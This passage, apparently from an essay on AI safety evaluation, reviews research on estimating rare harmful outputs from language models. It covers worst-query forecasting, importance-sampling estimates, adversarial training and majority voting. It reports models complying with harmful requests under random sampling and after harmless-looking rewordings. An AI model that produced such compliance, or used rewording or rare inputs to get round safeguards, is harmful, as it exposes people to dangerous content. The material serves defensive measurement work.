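Repeated runs also help to show how precise a result is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. If all five runs of every task agreed, one run per task would give exactly the right score, but nobody could know this without second runs. They prove that any valid confidence interval based only on single runs has to remain fairly wide. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the pairs rarely disagree, the interval can be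 much narrower.

On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals on average than 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 cases. The median reduction in width was 31%. But the interval covers only the planned runs on those 880 tasks, so it provides no assurance about other inputs.

### Forecasting from a small test

Measuring p(x) for each input can reveal more than recording a single pass or failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested.

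The method uses only the ten test queries with the highest p(x) to estimate how the highest p(x) grows with the number of queries. It assumes that ln(1/p) for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p(x) of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a p(x) of 0.1%. Then ln(1/p(x)) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in queries, p(x) is 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000, 2.1% for the worst in 100,000 and 5.4% for the worst in a million.

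In the main experiments, a language model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate this without repeated sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer should therefore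 treat a single forecast as a rough guide.

Two of the other quantities they forecast show which failures voting could remove. The first is the share of queries with p(x) above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, this share is the failure rate that would remain after unlimited votes. Forecasts for thresholds from 10% to 90% were typically off by a factor of six or seven. The second quantity is the highest p(x) of any query. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about when this would exceed one half.

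The other quantity is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, and voting would then reduce it greatly. If 500,000 queries each have a p(x) of 0.001%, at least one failure is almost certain, but three votes per query reduce the chance to about 0.015%.

These forecasts all assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. The method is therefore useful for ordinary growth in the number of users, but much less useful against someone who uses each reply to improve the next attempt.

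### Estimating very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024) at ARC. If a failure has a probability far below 1/n, a random test of n inputs almost always finds nothing, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion with only about 65,000 runs. To check the estimates, they ran the models on more than four billion random inputs.

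Some of the methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the effect of the search. The others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to unobserved values. Both kinds did better than random sampling, and searching usually did best. But the models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and the "failure" was a particular next token.

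*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that searching often fails for the rarest outputs, giving an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead use the model's internal activity to break the rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a chance of one in a million could become six steps with a chance of one in ten each. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates counted more, as they probably should for a catastrophic failure. These experiments also used very small models.

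In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and how their replies vary under random sampling. They gave five open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

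Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the altered one gives it once in ten. About 50 of every 500 replies from the altered model are then harmful. Each is counted as a thousandth of a reply, because the original model was a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total is 0.05 harmful replies in 500, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

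Their most important result for voting came from having another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. Three votes would almost eliminate the original failure but only halve the risk for the reworded request. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 0.02% to 45%, where three votes would barely help. A low p(x) for one wording is therefore poor evidence that p(x) is low for another.

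Angell and colleagues could also predict the worst p(x) among unseen requests from the requests they had measured. But they split the rewordings at random, so most unseen requests were new versions of questions already in the test. Predicting the risk for entirely new questions would presumably be harder.

### Searching for the worst input

Voting doesn't find the inputs that fool most runs, so developers still need adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Redwood Research tried it on a filter for text in which someone gets injured. People used a special tool to find harmful text that the filter missed, and the researchers used these failures to improve the filter. They also found they could set the filter very conservatively. Like requiring a unanimous vote, this makes sense when refusing does little harm.

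Failing to find an attack doesn't prove there isn't one. In an example from Christiano, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, so a team that searches ten times as long finds only three or four more. Attackers who together have much more time than the testers will find failures that the testers missed.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching for failures can mislead, either by looking in the wrong place and missing them or by finding inputs too rare ever to occur in practice. The second problem matters less for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker can send a rare input on purpose.

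Wu and Hilton suggest that if developers could accurately estimate the probability of a harmful output, they could train the model to reduce that estimate directly. If the estimate comes from a search, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because it depends on finding an example of such an output. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity might work even when nobody can find one. This was usually less accurate than searching in Wu and Hilton's tests, but the two most accurate methods in Parulekar and Liu's tests used internal activity.

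Formal verification would prove that no input causes a failure, so there would be no need to search for one. But it requires a precise definition of failure, and nobody knows how to define "harmful" precisely in a way that covers everything an agent might do.

Voting would still help after successful worst-case training, unless the training brought p(x) to exactly zero on every input. If training guaranteed that the message-handling agent failed at most 0.1% of the time on any message, including one written by an attacker, the agent could still fail ten times a day when handling 10,000 messages a day. A majority vote of five would reduce this to at most one failure in about 27 years. An attacker who sent a million messages a day would succeed only about once in 100 days.
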